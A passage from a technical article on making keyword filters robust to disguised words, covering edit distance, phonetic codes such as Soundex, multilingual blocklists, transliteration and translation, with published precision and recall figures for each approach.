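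Late detection is harder to avoid. By the time "rd" arrives, everyone has already seen "my pass" and "wo", so blocking the last piece leaves most of the word on the screen. The filter could hold every message for a few seconds in case another piece follows, but this would slow the conversation. If the service runs on several servers, they also have to share each user's recent text.

A window also creates a privacy risk. A filter that checks each message separately can delete its copy immediately, but a window requires the operator to store some of what every user writes, including permitted and possibly private messages. Keeping the text only in working memory and deleting it after a minute reduces the risk, but a sender can then evade the filter by waiting a minute between pieces.

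Two people can also get past per-user windows by each sending half a word. A shared window for the whole chat room would catch them, but it would also join words from unrelated users. A single sender can also put other words between the pieces. The Roblox user who gave a chat app's name in two halves wrote "ends with" between them, so deleting separators wouldn't have joined the halves.

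## Matching by edit distance and by sound

Misspellings such as "vagra", "vaigra" and "viagta" consist of ordinary letters with no separators, so normalising and rejoining don't repair them. A filter can catch them by measuring how far each word is from a blocklist entry. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. The operator sets a tolerance, the largest distance that still counts as a match, and a tolerance of 0 allows only exact matches.

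### Counting the edits

Wagner and Fischer (1974), in *The String-to-String Correction Problem*, describe the standard way to calculate the distance. The program compares the beginnings of the two strings and works up to the whole. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of the sender's word and the first j letters of the blocklist entry. Then

D(i, j) = min{ D(i − 1, j − 1) + c, D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1 },

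where c is 0 if the last letters of the two beginnings are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options are to keep or replace the last letter of the sender's word, to delete it, or to insert the last letter of the entry after it. To start the calculation, D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, because it takes i deletions to reduce i letters to nothing and j insertions to build j letters from nothing.

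This is the full table for "sapm" and the entry `spam`:

| | (none) | s | p | a | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| p | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| m | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In row "a" and column "p", for example, the program can add one to the 0 diagonally above, the 1 directly above or the 1 on the left, and the smallest result is 1. The bottom right cell gives the distance between the whole words, which is 2. The work is proportional to the product of the two lengths, so to compare two eight-letter words, the program fills in 64 cells besides the starting values.

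The misspelling "psswrd" is 2 edits from `password` because it is missing an "a" and an "o", and one edit can add only one letter. "passwrod" is also 2 edits away. It has the right length, but two of its letters are in the wrong positions, and one substitution fixes only one of them.

The typist made only one slip in "passwrod", but it counts as two edits. Frederick Damerau's 1964 paper *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* treats a swap of neighbouring letters as a single error, like a wrong, missing or extra letter. Damerau assumed that an unknown word contained at most one such error, and in a test on garbled text his program found the right word for over 95% of these errors. To count swaps this way, a program adds a fourth option to the minimum, D(i − 2, j − 2) + 1, which applies when the last two letters of one beginning are those of the other in reverse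 order. In the table for "sapm", this lowers the cell in row "p" and column "a" from 2 to 1, and the final distance also falls to 1. Likewise, "passwrod" is then 1 edit from `password`. This is a considerable gain for a filter, which can catch swaps, among the easiest alterations to read, without raising the tolerance to 2.

Most accidental misspellings are close to the intended word. The developer of After the Deadline, a spelling checker, found that the correct word was within two edits of the misspelling 96% of the time and exactly three edits away another 1.5% of the time, counting a swap of two letters as one edit. Someone trying to get past a filter can make more changes than that.

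### Changes that cost nothing

Plain edit distance gives the same weight to a change that readers hardly notice and one that makes the word unreadable. "v1@gr@" is easy to read but is 3 edits from the six-letter word `viagra`. "v.1.@.g.r.@" is 8 edits away, and a filter that allowed 8 edits would also match every word of up to eight letters.

Wagner and Fischer's method allows a different weight for each pair of characters. They suggest that this could help with typing errors, since someone aiming for "A" is more likely to hit "S" than "Y". *Revealing Non-Alphabetical Guises of Spam-Trigger Vocables* (Rojas-Galeano, 2013) applies the idea to disguised spam words. Its program adds nothing to the distance for replacing a letter with a listed look-alike, such as "@" for "a", or for inserting one of eight separators, such as a hyphen or an asterisk. It adds 1 for every other edit. "v.1.@.g.r.@"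 is therefore at distance 0 from "viagra", which leaves the full tolerance for unlisted changes. The method needs a blocklist of plain words and a list of the zero-weight changes, but no training.

He tested it on 186 spellings of "viagra" from Rob Cockerham's web page. It matched 150 of them at distance 0, 26 at distance 1, and 10 at distance 2 or more. A tolerance of 2 caught 99%. He thought people would hardly recognize the furthest spelling, which was at distance 3.

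A tolerance of 1 would have caught 176 of the 186, or 95%, so raising it to 2 gained only eight or nine spellings. Rojas-Galeano didn't try the method on innocent words, so the test doesn't measure how many of them the higher tolerance would wrongly flag. "Diagram" is 2 edits from `viagra` (replace the "v" with a "d" and add an "m"), and so is "Niagara". A filter with the tolerance he suggests would flag both. With a tolerance of 1, both pass if the filter compares only whole words. If it also looks for approximate matches inside longer words, it will still flag "diagram", because "diagra" is one edit from `viagra`.

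In a second test, a program altered 100 phrases common in spam, making 100 versions of each phrase at each rate of alteration. When it altered 10% or 20% of the characters, more than 90% of the versions stayed within 2 edits of the original. At 50%, the limit had to be raised to 4 edits to include the same share. Four edits is a much stricter limit for a whole phrase than for a six-letter word, though, and this test also included no non-spam phrases.

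Because the method ignored extra copies of a letter, it also counted the second letter of a genuine double as an edit. "Free access pass" has four double letters, which put the phrase about 4 edits from its own variants, and `password` would presumably start 1 edit away from its own. Rojas-Galeano left two other problems unsolved, spaces between letters and swapped letters. Damerau's extra option handles the swaps. Not counting spaces as edits would rejoin "via gra" but also bring back the false matches across word boundaries.

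### Why short words need a lower tolerance

The cost of a higher tolerance shows up in a later experiment. Mogollón Pinzón and Rojas-Galeano, in *A genomics–based profanity–safe Web forum* (2015), describe a forum filter with the same free changes, which covers obscenities with asterisks. They ran it on 300 comments containing obscenities, taken from the forums of a Colombian newspaper, and compared the number of detections with the number of obscenities they had labelled themselves. These are their results for words of four to nine letters:

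| Letters in the word | Tolerance 0 | Tolerance 1 | Tolerance 2 | Tolerance 3 | True occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 186 | 1,920 | 12,277 | 21,449 | 205 |
| 5 | 115 | 281 | 2,517 | 9,502 | 136 |
| 6 | 32 | 60 | 461 | 4,688 | 33 |
| 7 | 28 | 29 | 85 | 647 | 33 |
| 8 | 19 | 25 | 34 | 94 | 26 |
| 9 | 33 | 36 | 53 | 92 | 43 |

For four-letter words, a tolerance of 1 produced 1,920 detections. At most 205 were correct, so at least 1,715 were false alarms and precision was no higher than 11%. At a tolerance of 2, precision was below 2%. For eight-letter words, raising the tolerance from 0 to 2 increased the number of detections only from 19 to 34, of which at least eight were false.

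The reason is that a longer word leaves more letters that still have to match. Suppose a filter allows only substitutions, and consider a random string of m letters. A blocklist entry of the same length has

1 + 25m + 25² × m(m − 1)/2

strings within two substitutions of it: the entry itself, those with one of its m letters replaced by any of the 25 others, and those with two replaced. Dividing by 26^m, the number of possible strings, gives the chance of an accidental match. The table adds the equivalent calculation for a tolerance of 3:

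| Tolerance | Four-letter entry | Eight-letter entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 457,000 | 1 in 209 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 2 | 1 in 119 | 1 in 12 million |
| 3 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 234,000 |

Allowing one more edit multiplies accidental matches by a larger factor for long entries than for short ones, but long entries start from such a low rate that the increase is acceptable. At a tolerance of four edits, every four-letter string matches every four-letter entry.

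Real words collide far more often than random strings, because they reuse the same combinations of letters. Even long entries have innocent neighbours:

| Entry | One edit away | Two edits away |
|---|---|---|
| `spam` | span, swam, spa | team, same, steam |
| `poison` | prison | person, potion |
| `viagra` | | diagram, Niagara |
| `password` | passwords | passport |

Mogollón Pinzón and Rojas-Galeano recommend a tolerance of 0 for words of up to six letters and 1 or 2 for longer ones. They judged each setting by how close its number of detections came to the true number. By that standard, 1, not 2, was the best setting for all three of the longer lengths in the table. The standard is weak because misses and false alarms can cancel out. The 25 detections for eight-letter words could be 25 correct ones, or 20 correct ones and five false alarms. Since every comment contained an obscenity, the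 experiment also can't show the false positive rate for ordinary comments. Neither weakness casts doubt on the enormous counts for short words.

Instead of a number of edits, many programs use a similarity score that takes length into account. *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (2026), a paper on private information in speech transcripts, gives the formula used by RapidFuzz, a popular matching library:

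score = 100 × 2M / (a + b),

where M is the number of matching characters and a and b are the lengths of the two strings. Replacing one letter reduces the score to 75 in a four-letter word and to 87.5 in an eight-letter word. With a threshold of 85, the filter accepts one replaced letter only in words of seven letters or more, which is also where a tolerance of 1 began to pay off in the Colombian comments.

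The formula penalizes missing letters less. "Spa" scores 86 against `spam`, so a threshold of 85 would flag an advertisement for a hotel spa. According to the paper, no single threshold is generally accepted, and its tests cover ten.

The best threshold also depends on the kind of text the program compares. In a simulated merger of two companies' customer records, *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026) lowered the required similarity from 0.80 to 0.70. Precision for company names fell from 0.909 to 0.490, mostly because different firms' names began with the same word. Precision for people's names stayed above 0.99 because the program compared people only within the same company. This is a reason to give each blocklist entry its own tolerance, as the forum filter allows.

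To choose that tolerance, an operator needs to test harmless words that resemble the entry, because a random sample can miss false matches. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a matcher that compared three-letter fragments of company names raised no false alarms on random pairs of unrelated companies, but it wrongly matched 4.6% of unrelated pairs that shared a distinctive word. Checking each entry against a dictionary and a list of place names would have turned up "diagram" and "Niagara" before any customer complained.

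### Leaving real words alone

Another way to prevent these false alarms is to apply approximate matching only to words that aren't in a dictionary. Sood, Antin and Churchill adopted this rule in *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection* (2012) after a pilot run flagged "shirt", "fitch" and the first names "Mike" and "Ash". Their program first looks for exact matches with a blocklist. It then skips any word that appears in an English dictionary or a list of first names, and measures the edit distance from each remaining word to the blocklist entries. It flags a word if the distance is below a threshold that depends on the word's length, or if the distance equals the number of punctuation marks in the word. The second condition catches "v!@gr@", which has three punctuation marks and is three edits from `viagra`. Taken literally, it would also flag the smiley ":-)", which is three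 edits from every three-letter entry.

The dictionary rule leaves "prison", "passport" and "diagram" alone, but it also lets through any disguise that is itself a word. A lender can evade a ban on `loan` by advertising "a fast lone", which most readers will understand. An entry for `password` no longer catches "passwords", which is in the dictionary, unless the operator adds the plural or the program reduces words to their stems before comparing them. A misspelling that is also a first name gets through too, while surnames, brands and places missing from both lists can still set off the filter. A larger dictionary reduces these false alarms but gives senders more words to use as disguises.

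Sood and colleagues tested the program on 6,354 comments from a social news site. At least three online workers had judged whether each comment contained profanity, including disguised profanity, and the researchers dropped the few comments on which fewer than two-thirds agreed. About 600 comments, or 9.4%, were profane. The last two columns of this table are estimates from the published precision and recall, rounded to the nearest five:

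| Method | Precision | Recall | Profane comments found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blocklist | 0.56 | 0.37 | 220 | 175 |
| Two blocklists | 0.52 | 0.39 | 235 | 215 |
| One blocklist and edit distance | 0.55 | 0.42 | 250 | 205 |
| Trained classifier | 0.84 | 0.42 | 250 | 50 |
| Any of classifier, blocklist and edit distance | 0.62 | 0.64 | 380 | 235 |

Matching by edit distance found about 30 more profane comments and raised about 30 more false alarms. The second blocklist did worse, finding about 15 more profane comments and raising 40 more false alarms. The gain from edit distance was still small, and the program missed 58% of the profane comments. Either most of the missed comments contained no near-misspelling of a listed word, or the length threshold and the dictionary rule kept the program from flagging it. The published figures don't separate these causes.

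The trained classifier was a support vector machine, which learns how much weight to give each feature of a text. Its features were word stems and pairs of neighbouring words. It had the same recall as the blocklist with edit distance but raised a quarter as many false alarms.

When the researchers required the classifier to agree with either the blocklist or edit distance, precision was 0.90 and recall was 0.20. About half of what the classifier caught was therefore missed by the other two methods, and vice versa, which explains why flagging a comment on any of the three signals raised recall to 0.64. An operator could block the comments that meet the agreement requirement and send the other flagged comments to a moderator.

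### Codes for sound

Some respellings are easy to understand but differ from the entry in too many letters for edit distance to catch. "Cazeeno" is 3 edits from `casino`, but anyone who reads it aloud will hear the word. Sound-alikes were the most common disguise in the messages that Wang and colleagues collected.

A phonetic code is a short string that stands for the approximate sound of a word, and words that sound alike should get the same code. Robert Russell patented the first such system for matching names in 1918. Soundex, the best-known descendant, works as follows:

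1. Keep the first letter.
2. Replace later consonants with digits: 1 for b, f, p and v; 2 for c, g, j, k, q, s, x and z; 3 for d and t; 4 for l; 5 for m and n; 6 for r.
3. Drop the vowels, along with h, w and y, and write neighbouring letters with the same digit only once.
4. Cut the code to one letter and three digits, adding zeros if it is too short.

In `password`, the "p" stays, the two "s"s become a single 2, the "r" becomes 6 and the "d" becomes 3, giving the code P263. "Psswrd", "passwrod" and "pazzwurd" have the same code, so a filter that compares codes catches all three. "Cazeeno" and `casino` both have the code C250.

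The code P263 also belongs to "Packard" and "Picard". `viagra` is V260, like "vigor", "vicar" and "voucher", so a shop that used Soundex to keep out drug advertisements would also flag messages containing the word "voucher". Soundex can also miss an obvious sound-alike because it keeps the first letter, so "Kazeeno" is K250 while "casino" is C250.

Özbey, Kaplan and Kahya (2026), in *Evaluation of Phonetic Encoding Algorithms on Transcription Datasets*, compared more than twenty codes for English on 10,000 words with known pronunciations. Their sensitivity score rewards a system for giving similar codes to words that sound similar, and their specificity score for giving different codes to words that don't:

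| System | Words per code | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's original | 7.48 | 93.9 | 79.7 |
| Soundex | 4.44 | 90.2 | 88.8 |
| Metaphone | 2.54 | 89.4 | 93.6 |
| Match Rating | 1.98 | 86.1 | 95.4 |

Match Rating drops most vowels but leaves the consonants unchanged. Soundex merges consonants into groups after the first letter, and Russell's system merges the first letter too. More merging finds more sound-alikes but also matches more unrelated words. Metaphone, which has detailed rules for English spelling, such as rules for letter pairs that make one sound, had the best overall score of the codes.

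The figures overstate how well standard Soundex performs, because it stops after four characters, whereas Özbey and colleagues let every code run to its full length. They found that shorter codes merge more words and follow the pronunciation less closely. The test words were also correctly spelled, so the scores don't show how well any of the codes handles deliberately disguised words.

Phonetic codes depend on the language. *LipSpell* (2026) points out that Soundex and Metaphone were designed mainly for English names, and that the accuracy of spelling checkers built on such rules varies sharply between scripts. Chinese needs a different method, since one character usually stands for a whole syllable. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) describes a program that slides a window along a comment and compares the text inside it with every forbidden word of the same length. The window matches if each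 of its characters sounds like the character in the same position of the forbidden word. The program treats these matches only as candidates, because many ordinary Chinese words sound like other words.

### Combining sound and spelling

Edit distance and phonetic codes make different mistakes, so a filter can require both to match. Here is how the two methods treat some neighbours of `viagra`:

| Word | Edits | Soundex code | Tolerance 2 | Same code | Both |
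|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| viaggra | 1 | V260 | flag | flag | flag |
| viagta | 1 | V230 | flag | pass | pass |
| fiagra | 1 | F260 | flag | pass | pass |
| viiiiagra | 3 | V260 | pass | flag | pass |
| diagram | 2 | D265 | flag | pass | pass |
| Niagara | 2 | N260 | flag | pass | pass |
| vicar | 3 | V260 | pass | flag | pass |
| voucher | 6 | V260 | pass | flag | pass |

Requiring a match by both edit distance and sound removes all four false alarms but misses three of the four disguised words. Accepting either kind of match catches every disguised word but also flags every innocent one. GNU Aspell, a free spelling checker, also combines the two methods, but mistakes matter less in a spelling checker than in a filter because the writer chooses whether to accept its suggestions.

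Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, used both sound and edit distance to collect misspellings that people had actually written. They took over 18 million texts from nine collections, including social media posts, Wikipedia discussions and search queries, and grouped all the words by a modified Soundex code. Ordinary Soundex can't handle "pa55word" because it has no rule for digits. The modified version treats look-alike characters as the letters they resemble, and it can keep the first two letters of a word instead of one. For any target word, their system, ANTHRO, returns the words that have the same code and are within a chosen edit distance. For "democrats" it finds "demokRATs", which is one edit away. For "dirty" it finds "dirrrty" only if the chosen distance is at least 2.

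In a collection of more than 600,000 misspellings, people hyphenated words ("de-pres-sion"), repeated letters, and used capitals to bring out a second word inside the first. Le and colleagues point out that repeated letters are a particular problem for spelling checkers with a fixed tolerance, because a sender can always add another. Limiting repeated letters before measuring edit distance solves most of this problem.

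The researchers also checked whether the misspellings that other programs generate occur in real posts. They started from five common offensive words and counted a spelling as real if at least fifty people had used it on Reddit, a discussion site. For a second check, they used about 3,000 offensive words and 34 million comments on news sites:

| Source of the misspellings | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
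|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82% | 56% |
| TextBugger, which imitates typing errors | 52% | 7% |
| VIPER, which adds accents | 3% | 0.1% |
| DeepWordBug, which uses look-alike letters | 0% | 0.3% |

ANTHRO had an advantage because its misspellings came from real posts and, in some cases, news sites. The figures for accents and look-alikes are low partly because so many variants are possible. Thousands of people could be using look-alikes without any one spelling reaching fifty users. Still, a tester who generates all the altered text by rule will put a lot of effort into spellings that hardly anyone types. Misspellings from the operator's own logs are a better starting point.

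Le and colleagues then used the collection to attack trained classifiers. Their program replaced words in abusive messages with real misspellings until the classifier's label changed. It succeeded with 71% to 82% of the messages against BERT, depending on the test dataset, but with at most 15% against a classifier that received only the phonetic codes. When the program could also use TextBugger's typing errors, which often change a word's sound, as "viagta" does, its success rate against the phonetic classifier rose to 86% on one dataset and 92% on another.

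### Keeping the search fast

A literal-string filter reads each message once, however long the blocklist is. Approximate matching loses this advantage if the program compares every word with every entry. Comparing one eight-letter word with 10,000 eight-letter entries would require filling in 640,000 table cells.

One shortcut is to list the misspellings in advance. According to After the Deadline, a word of n letters has 54n + 25 variants within one edit: n deletions, n − 1 swaps, 26n substitutions and 26(n + 1) insertions. `password` therefore has 457 variants, and 10,000 entries of that length have about 4.6 million. A server can easily hold that many in memory and search them like an ordinary blocklist. Within two edits, there are roughly 200,000 variants per entry and two billion in total, counting duplicates.

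For higher tolerances, a program can store the blocklist as a trie, a tree in which entries with the same beginning share a branch. It calculates the table rows for "pass" only once when checking `password`, `passport` and `passcode`. Once every number in a row exceeds the tolerance, the program can skip the rest of the branch, because no number in a later row can be within the tolerance.

Exact search can also reduce the number of edit-distance comparisons. If the tolerance is 1 and the filter splits `password` into "pass" and "word", a single insertion, deletion or substitution can change at most one half. The filter can therefore search for the halves with its usual method and measure edit distance only where it finds one. Swapping the two letters on either side of the split, as in "paswsord", changes both halves, so the filter has to handle that case separately.

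With a phonetic index like ANTHRO's, the program stores entries under their phonetic codes and compares a word only with entries that share its code. This is very fast, but it misses every disguise that changes the code, so an operator who adds the index for speed also accepts the lower recall of requiring a match by both sound and edit distance.

### Name matching at banks

Banks have used approximate matching for years to check customers against lists of people under sanctions, and a test from November 2026 gives an idea of how well it works on different kinds of respelling. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, took 7,103 entries from the British and European Union lists and invented 12,200 customers. Some were listed people under altered names, 200 for each kind of alteration, and the others were innocent. The program raised an alert when a RapidFuzz score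 that ignores word order reached 85:

| Change to the listed name | Share found |
|---|---|
| Word order changed or a part dropped | 100% |
| One or two typing errors | 99% |
| Turkish spelling of a name originally in Cyrillic | 90.5% |
| Turkish spelling of a name of Arabic origin | 69% |

Typing errors hardly mattered, since one or two wrong letters make little difference to a full name. Arabic names were harder because the spelling changes in several places at once. The Turkish form of "Abd al-Rahman" is "Abdurrahman", and the two score only 75 on the simple measure given earlier. Lowering the threshold to 75 would catch this pair, but the program was already raising too many alerts, flagging about 135 innocent customers for every 1,000 screened.

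That number would be lower at a real bank, because Huyut deliberately included many customers whose names matched or resembled a listed person's. The misses may be more typical, although the altered names came from rules rather than actual customers.

Huyut also tried adding a language model that turns each name into a list of numbers, placing names it treats as similar close together. This raised the share of Arabic-origin names found from 69% to 74% and of Cyrillic names from 90.5% to 96%. The number of innocent customers flagged rose from about 135 to 177 per 1,000.

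## Foreign words and mixed-language text

Misspelled words usually keep some of the original's letters or its sound. "V1@gr@" still has half its letters, and "cazeeno" still sounds like `casino`. A translation keeps the meaning but may keep none of the characters. If a filter blocks `poison` and someone writes "veneno", the Spanish word for it, normalising the text will not turn "veneno" into `poison`.

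Edit distance is misleading here, as a few comparisons with `poison` show:

| Word | Language | Meaning | Edits from `poison` |
|---|---|---|---|
| poison | French | poison | 0 |
| poisson | French | fish | 1 |
| Gift | German | poison | 5 |
| veneno | Spanish | poison | 6 |
| яд | Russian | poison | 6 |

The Spanish word "veneno" is 6 edits from "poison", the maximum for two six-letter words, since replacing every letter takes six. Counting a swap of adjacent letters as one edit lowers the distance to 5, but only because "poison" happens to end in "on" and "veneno" in "no". A tolerance of 6 would match every word of up to six letters, and even a tolerance of 1 flags French fish recipes, because "poisson" (fish) is one edit from "poison".

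Foreign words reach a filter in four forms, and normalisation and edit distance help with only some of them:

| Input | Example | What normalisation recovers | What edit distance recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole message in another language | "¿Dónde está el veneno?" | nothing | nothing, except words the languages share |
| One foreign word in an English sentence | "Is there veneno in the shed?" | nothing | the same |
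| A word in another script | "виагра" for `viagra` | nothing without a transliteration table | small differences left after transliteration |
| A misspelled foreign word | "v3neno", "venenno" | the "3", if `veneno` is on the list | the extra letter, if `veneno` is on the list |

A blocklist treats a single Spanish word and a whole Spanish sentence the same way, but the sentence contains far more evidence of its language. Code-switching, the use of two or more languages in one sentence or conversation, is ordinary speech in Singapore and much of India, and most people who do it aren't hiding anything. It still weakens keyword filters, according to *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building language models for mixed-language text.

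Misspelled foreign words are the easiest of the four to handle, since the usual repairs work once the correct spelling is on the list. The repairs also cause the usual false alarms, such as flagging "Veneto", the region around Venice, which is one edit from `veneno`. A trained detector of disguised words can benefit from training on several languages. The multilingual model from Huertas-García and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.89 on Italian, against 0.71 for a single-language model. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The researchers' own program disguised the test words, so the scores may be lower for spellings that people invent.

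### A list for each language

The simplest remedy is to add translations to the blocklist. The filter can block Spanish `veneno` ("poison") in every message, because it isn't an English word. But if it also blocks the German equivalent, `Gift`, in every message and ignores capitals, it will flag "Happy birthday! Your gift is in the post".

Suppose a site receives 980,000 English messages and 20,000 German ones, and one in a thousand in each language contains the word "gift". A shared list flags 980 messages about presents and 20 about poison, so the entry has a precision of 2%. The operator could instead apply a separate German list only to messages that a program identifies as German. If the program misidentifies 1% of the messages in each language, the entry flags about 10 English messages and 20 German ones, and precision rises to about two-thirds.

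Separate lists for each language don't help when a word has two meanings in one language. In Swedish, "gift" means both "poison" and "married". Looking up each new entry in dictionaries for every language users write in will reveal most of these double meanings.

Translating the list word for word also leaves out grammatical forms. The Russian noun "яд" (poison) has ten forms, including "яда" and "ядами", where English has only "poison" and "poisons". German joins nouns into compounds, so whole-word matching on `gift` (poison) misses "Rattengift" (rat poison), while substring matching also flags the English word "gifted".

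Chernyak (2017), in *Comparison of String Similarity Measures for Obscenity Filtering*, measured how much word forms matter in Russian. The study used a list of just over 4,000 obscene words and derivatives that a government agency had banned from Russian web addresses. The test texts ranged from classical poetry to social media and contained 60,868 different words, of which annotators marked 1,261 as obscene. The last two columns are estimates from the published precision and recall:

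| Method | Precision | Recall | Obscene words found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.73 | 0.14 | 172 | 64 |
| Match on dictionary form | 0.68 | 0.32 | 403 | 189 |
| Match on stem | 0.61 | 0.40 | 508 | 323 |
| Shared fragments | 0.16 | 0.62 | 782 | 4,173 |

Even with a list of 4,000 entries, exact matching missed 86% of the obscene words. Reducing the words in both the text and the list to their stems almost tripled recall but moderately reduced precision. The last method scores a word by how often its fragments occur in the list. It found compounds that the others missed, but it also tended to flag ordinary verbs because so many Russian verbs end in "-ать".

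These figures count each distinct word once, however often it occurs. Exact matching probably caught more than 14% of the obscenities in the running text, since common ones are more likely to be on the list.

Chernyak also tried edit distance, with limits of fewer than 5 and fewer than 8 edits. Precision was about 2%, no better than picking words at random, since 2.1% of the words were obscene. The two published results can't both be right, because the stricter limit has the higher recall. Both limits are also so loose that we can learn little from them about a tolerance of 1 or 2 edits.

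Chinese words hardly change their form, but the same character can occur in both rude and ordinary words, and no spaces show where a word ends. *Rephrasing Profanity in Chinese Text* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 幹, which is a strong swear word by itself but also part of 幹活 ("do work"), 枝幹 ("branches") and 幹部 ("manager"). A filter that blocked the character would also block harmless messages containing these words, which is the Scunthorpe problem.

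One program keeps a list of ordinary words to leave alone and uses 29 sets of rules to replace profanity with something milder. Some of the rules check the neighbouring characters. For instance, 三小 is a rude way of asking "what", but it also begins 三小時 ("three hours"), so the program replaces it only when it follows a verb.

On 2,389 sentences, 85.56% of the program's decisions were correct. The rule for ordinary words was correct 93% of the time. Another rule was correct only 56% of the time, mainly because it kept rewriting the name of a hamburger restaurant, and would have reached 94% if the program had recognized the name. New spellings were harder to handle because people write Taiwanese swear words with similar-sounding Mandarin characters and keep inventing combinations that aren't on the list. The researchers chose the test sentences by keyword, so the 85.56% doesn't cover profanity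 that contains none of those keywords.

### Identifying the language

A filter with a separate list for each language has to identify a text's language correctly to choose the right list. Language identifiers typically compare the letter sequences in a text with those common in each language, which works well on long, clean sentences. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight identifiers. The one with the highest F1 score on professionally translated sentences scored 94.1 on those and 59.2 on tweets.

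They also collected sentences that mix two languages, covering ten language pairs, and checked whether the two languages each program ranked most likely were the right ones. Most scores were close to zero. The best was 16%, for Basque and Spanish, and no program reached 1% for English and Hindi.

One reason is that a single word provides little evidence. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, examined GlotLID, which covers more than 2,000 languages. GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for a whole sentence but 0.31 for a single word. It also labelled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. The lone "veneno" in an English sentence is therefore hard to identify.

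An existing method called MaskLID finds the main language first, removes the words that fit it, and then identifies what is left. Radoła and colleagues improved it in two steps. They trained the identifier on single words as well as sentences, and then had a program look for the best assignment of all the words at once:

| Method | Mixed sentences fully correct | Single-language sentences fully correct |
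|---|---|---|
| MaskLID with GlotLID | 30% | 76% |
| MaskLID with the retrained identifier | 39% | 94% |
| Retrained identifier, all words assigned at once | 54% | 88% |

The last method still fails on almost half of the mixed sentences. It takes about 25 seconds to process 80 sentences on a desktop computer, so a million would take about three and a half days. The researchers also left out sentences of fewer than 20 characters, which would exclude many chat messages.

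A filter can apply the blocklist for every language that has a reasonable probability, instead of choosing one. An operator who knows that most users write in English and Spanish can always apply both lists. If an entry is harmless in one of the languages being checked, as `gift` is in English, the filter should send the text for review instead of blocking it.

### Transliteration to one script

Transliteration is writing a word of one language in the script of another. A Russian spammer may write "виагра", which a table of letter equivalents converts to "viagra". "Пассворд", an English word in Cyrillic letters, becomes "passvord", one edit from `password`.

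Transliteration replaces letters by sound and homoglyph folding replaces them by shape, so the two can turn the same word into different strings. The Cyrillic "с" and "р" look like the Latin "c" and "p" but stand for "s" and "r". Homoglyph folding therefore turns the Russian "сор" into "cop", while transliteration turns it into "sor". A filter that uses both has to apply each to a separate copy of the message.

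Converting everything to Latin letters also causes blocklist entries to match words they otherwise wouldn't. The Russian entry "яд" becomes "yad", which matches the first word of Yad Vashem, the Holocaust memorial in Jerusalem. Very short entries like this one are safer in their original script.

Many people type their own language in Latin letters, and they don't all spell it the same way. The Greek word for poison, "δηλητήριο", may appear as "dilitirio", based on its sound, or as "dhlhthrio", with "h" for "η" because the letters look alike. These spellings are 3 edits apart. A filter can list both or convert "h" and "i" to one letter in Greek text, but it first has to recognize the text as Greek. Radoła and colleagues expect the less standard ways of writing Arabic in Latin letters to be harder for language identifiers than the Hindi and Nepali they tested.

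Moderation tools built for English also have trouble with such text. *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection* (2026) advises against trusting them blindly on mixed or transliterated Indian languages. It describes a model that learns when to rely on an English abuse score, an Indian-language abuse score or a set of rules. When the model was trained on one collection of messages and tested on another, 88.3% of the messages in the tenth it rated most abusive were abusive, compared with 84.6% for a model without the extra signals. The gain is modest and requires training data.

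### Translation before matching

A filter can also machine-translate every message into English and then apply the English blocklist, so the operator doesn't have to maintain lists in languages that nobody on the staff speaks. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) makes a similar case for classifiers and predicts that translation will be most useful where no suitable classifier exists for the sender's language.

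When a filter checks translated text, it catches a word only if the translation contains the exact word on the list. Spanish "veneno" means both poison and venom, so a translator may produce "venom", which a filter that blocks only `poison` will miss. The blocklist therefore needs English synonyms. A translator may also leave words untranslated, such as the misspelled "v3neno" or a single Spanish word in an English sentence.

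Some translation models also tone down offensive text. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, needed translations as offensive as the originals, but report that most standard translation models either toned down the abuse, because of built-in safety filters, or mistranslated regional slang. A filter that checked only the toned-down translation would miss the abuse, so it should check the original too.

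Translation quality also varies greatly between languages. For *UbuntuGuard* (2026), Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues used Google Translate to turn English conversations and their accompanying safety rules into African languages. On an automatic quality measure, the Akan conversations scored 98 out of 100 and the Igbo ones 92, but the Igbo rules scored only 43. Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, scored 0.4 for conversations and zero for rules, and the researchers left it out. A filter would translate into English instead, and the scores could differ in that direction, but these results are a reason to test each language before relying on translation.

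### Comparison of meanings

Multilingual embeddings avoid choosing an English word. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and a multilingual model learns to give translations similar lists. The program compares two embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The filter flags a message if its similarity to a forbidden phrase exceeds a threshold. "Veneno" can match `poison` this way without sharing a letter with it.

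Related meanings can also have similar embeddings, so a vet's warning about poison may score as high as a threat to use it. Single words such as "gift" remain ambiguous, and in a long message one forbidden word may hardly affect the overall score. In Huyut's sanctions test, adding embeddings found more of the Arabic names but also flagged more innocent customers.

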